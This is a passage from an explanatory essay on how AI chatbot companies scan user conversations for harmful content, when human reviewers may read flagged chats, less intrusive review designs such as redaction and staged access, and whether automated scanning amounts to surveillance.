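OpenAI makes two exceptions to zero retention. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has people review them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, after which people may read flagged content. The company notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to innocent customers but also gives anyone misusing the service time to react.

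A bank can choose to keep its merger plans from Anthropic's reviewers, but people with personal accounts don't have that choice, even when they ask Claude about something like a divorce.

### Designs that intrude less

Running a second automated test before any person reads a flagged conversation protects more people than any other measure here. In the hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day, the test would keep at least 490,000 harmless conversations a day away from human readers, but it would also wrongly clear about ten harmful ones.

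A company can also hide details that reviewers don't need, as CDC's program does with telephone numbers. A named victim is one of the best signs of a real threat, so the company shouldn't simply delete names. Software could replace "Anna Smith" with "a named person", which hides her identity but still shows reviewers that the user named someone.

Reviewers could get access in steps. They would start with the flagged passage, open the rest of the conversation if the passage looked serious, and learn whose account it was only if they meant to act. They would dismiss most false flags at the first or second step, while the user was still anonymous. This takes longer, so an apparent plan for an attack that evening would need a faster route.

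Analysts can answer some questions without reading any conversations. A daily count of flags is enough to show that phishing is rising, and Clio's summaries can often show what kind of phishing it is. OpenAI's system for business customers even makes enforcement decisions from a category and a severity. A ban on that basis is risky, because a flag in a severe category can still be a false positive.

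Measuring what the tests miss is harder without intruding, because it means examining conversations that nothing has flagged. For common problems, a small random sample can be enough, like the 600 conversations that clinicians read in the Ash study. But in the invented service, only one in every 1.9 million conversations that the screen passes is harmful, so people could read thousands of private conversations without finding one.

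For rare harms, a stronger automated test could examine the sample first and pass on only what it marks. OpenAI has a similar system for customers on one of its private plans. It may keep flagged requests and a sample of their requests for automated safety review, and people can't read them unless the law requires it.

### Is machine reading surveillance?

All of these designs assume that a scan by software does the user little or no harm. Many users disagree. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described the anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. Critics can argue that such scanning searches everyone without any reason to suspect them, and that a company can lower a threshold at any time so that people read conversations that only software had scanned before.

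Anonymity doesn't satisfy everyone in public health either. In *Physician privacy concerns when disclosing patient data for public health purposes*, doctors generally agreed that patient data should be anonymous unless officials needed to contact the patient. Some wanted each patient's explicit consent as well.

Defenders can reply that a chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it. A probe adds a small calculation to work the model has already done, and if the score is low and the company discards it, nobody learns anything about the user. Without the scan, a company would have to rely on complaints from victims, have people read conversations at random, or accept more harm.

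The reply is convincing for a filter that checks an answer and keeps no record of it. It is much weaker for systems that store conversations, compare them across months and keep scores for years, because a reviewer, a hacker or a government could later use those records. Companies can narrow the difference by deleting low scores immediately and publishing how many conversations human reviewers read.

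Deletion doesn't help with self-censorship, though. Someone who believes that a stranger might read their messages may avoid asking about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, even if no person would have seen the question. Companies can't count these unasked questions the way they count flags.
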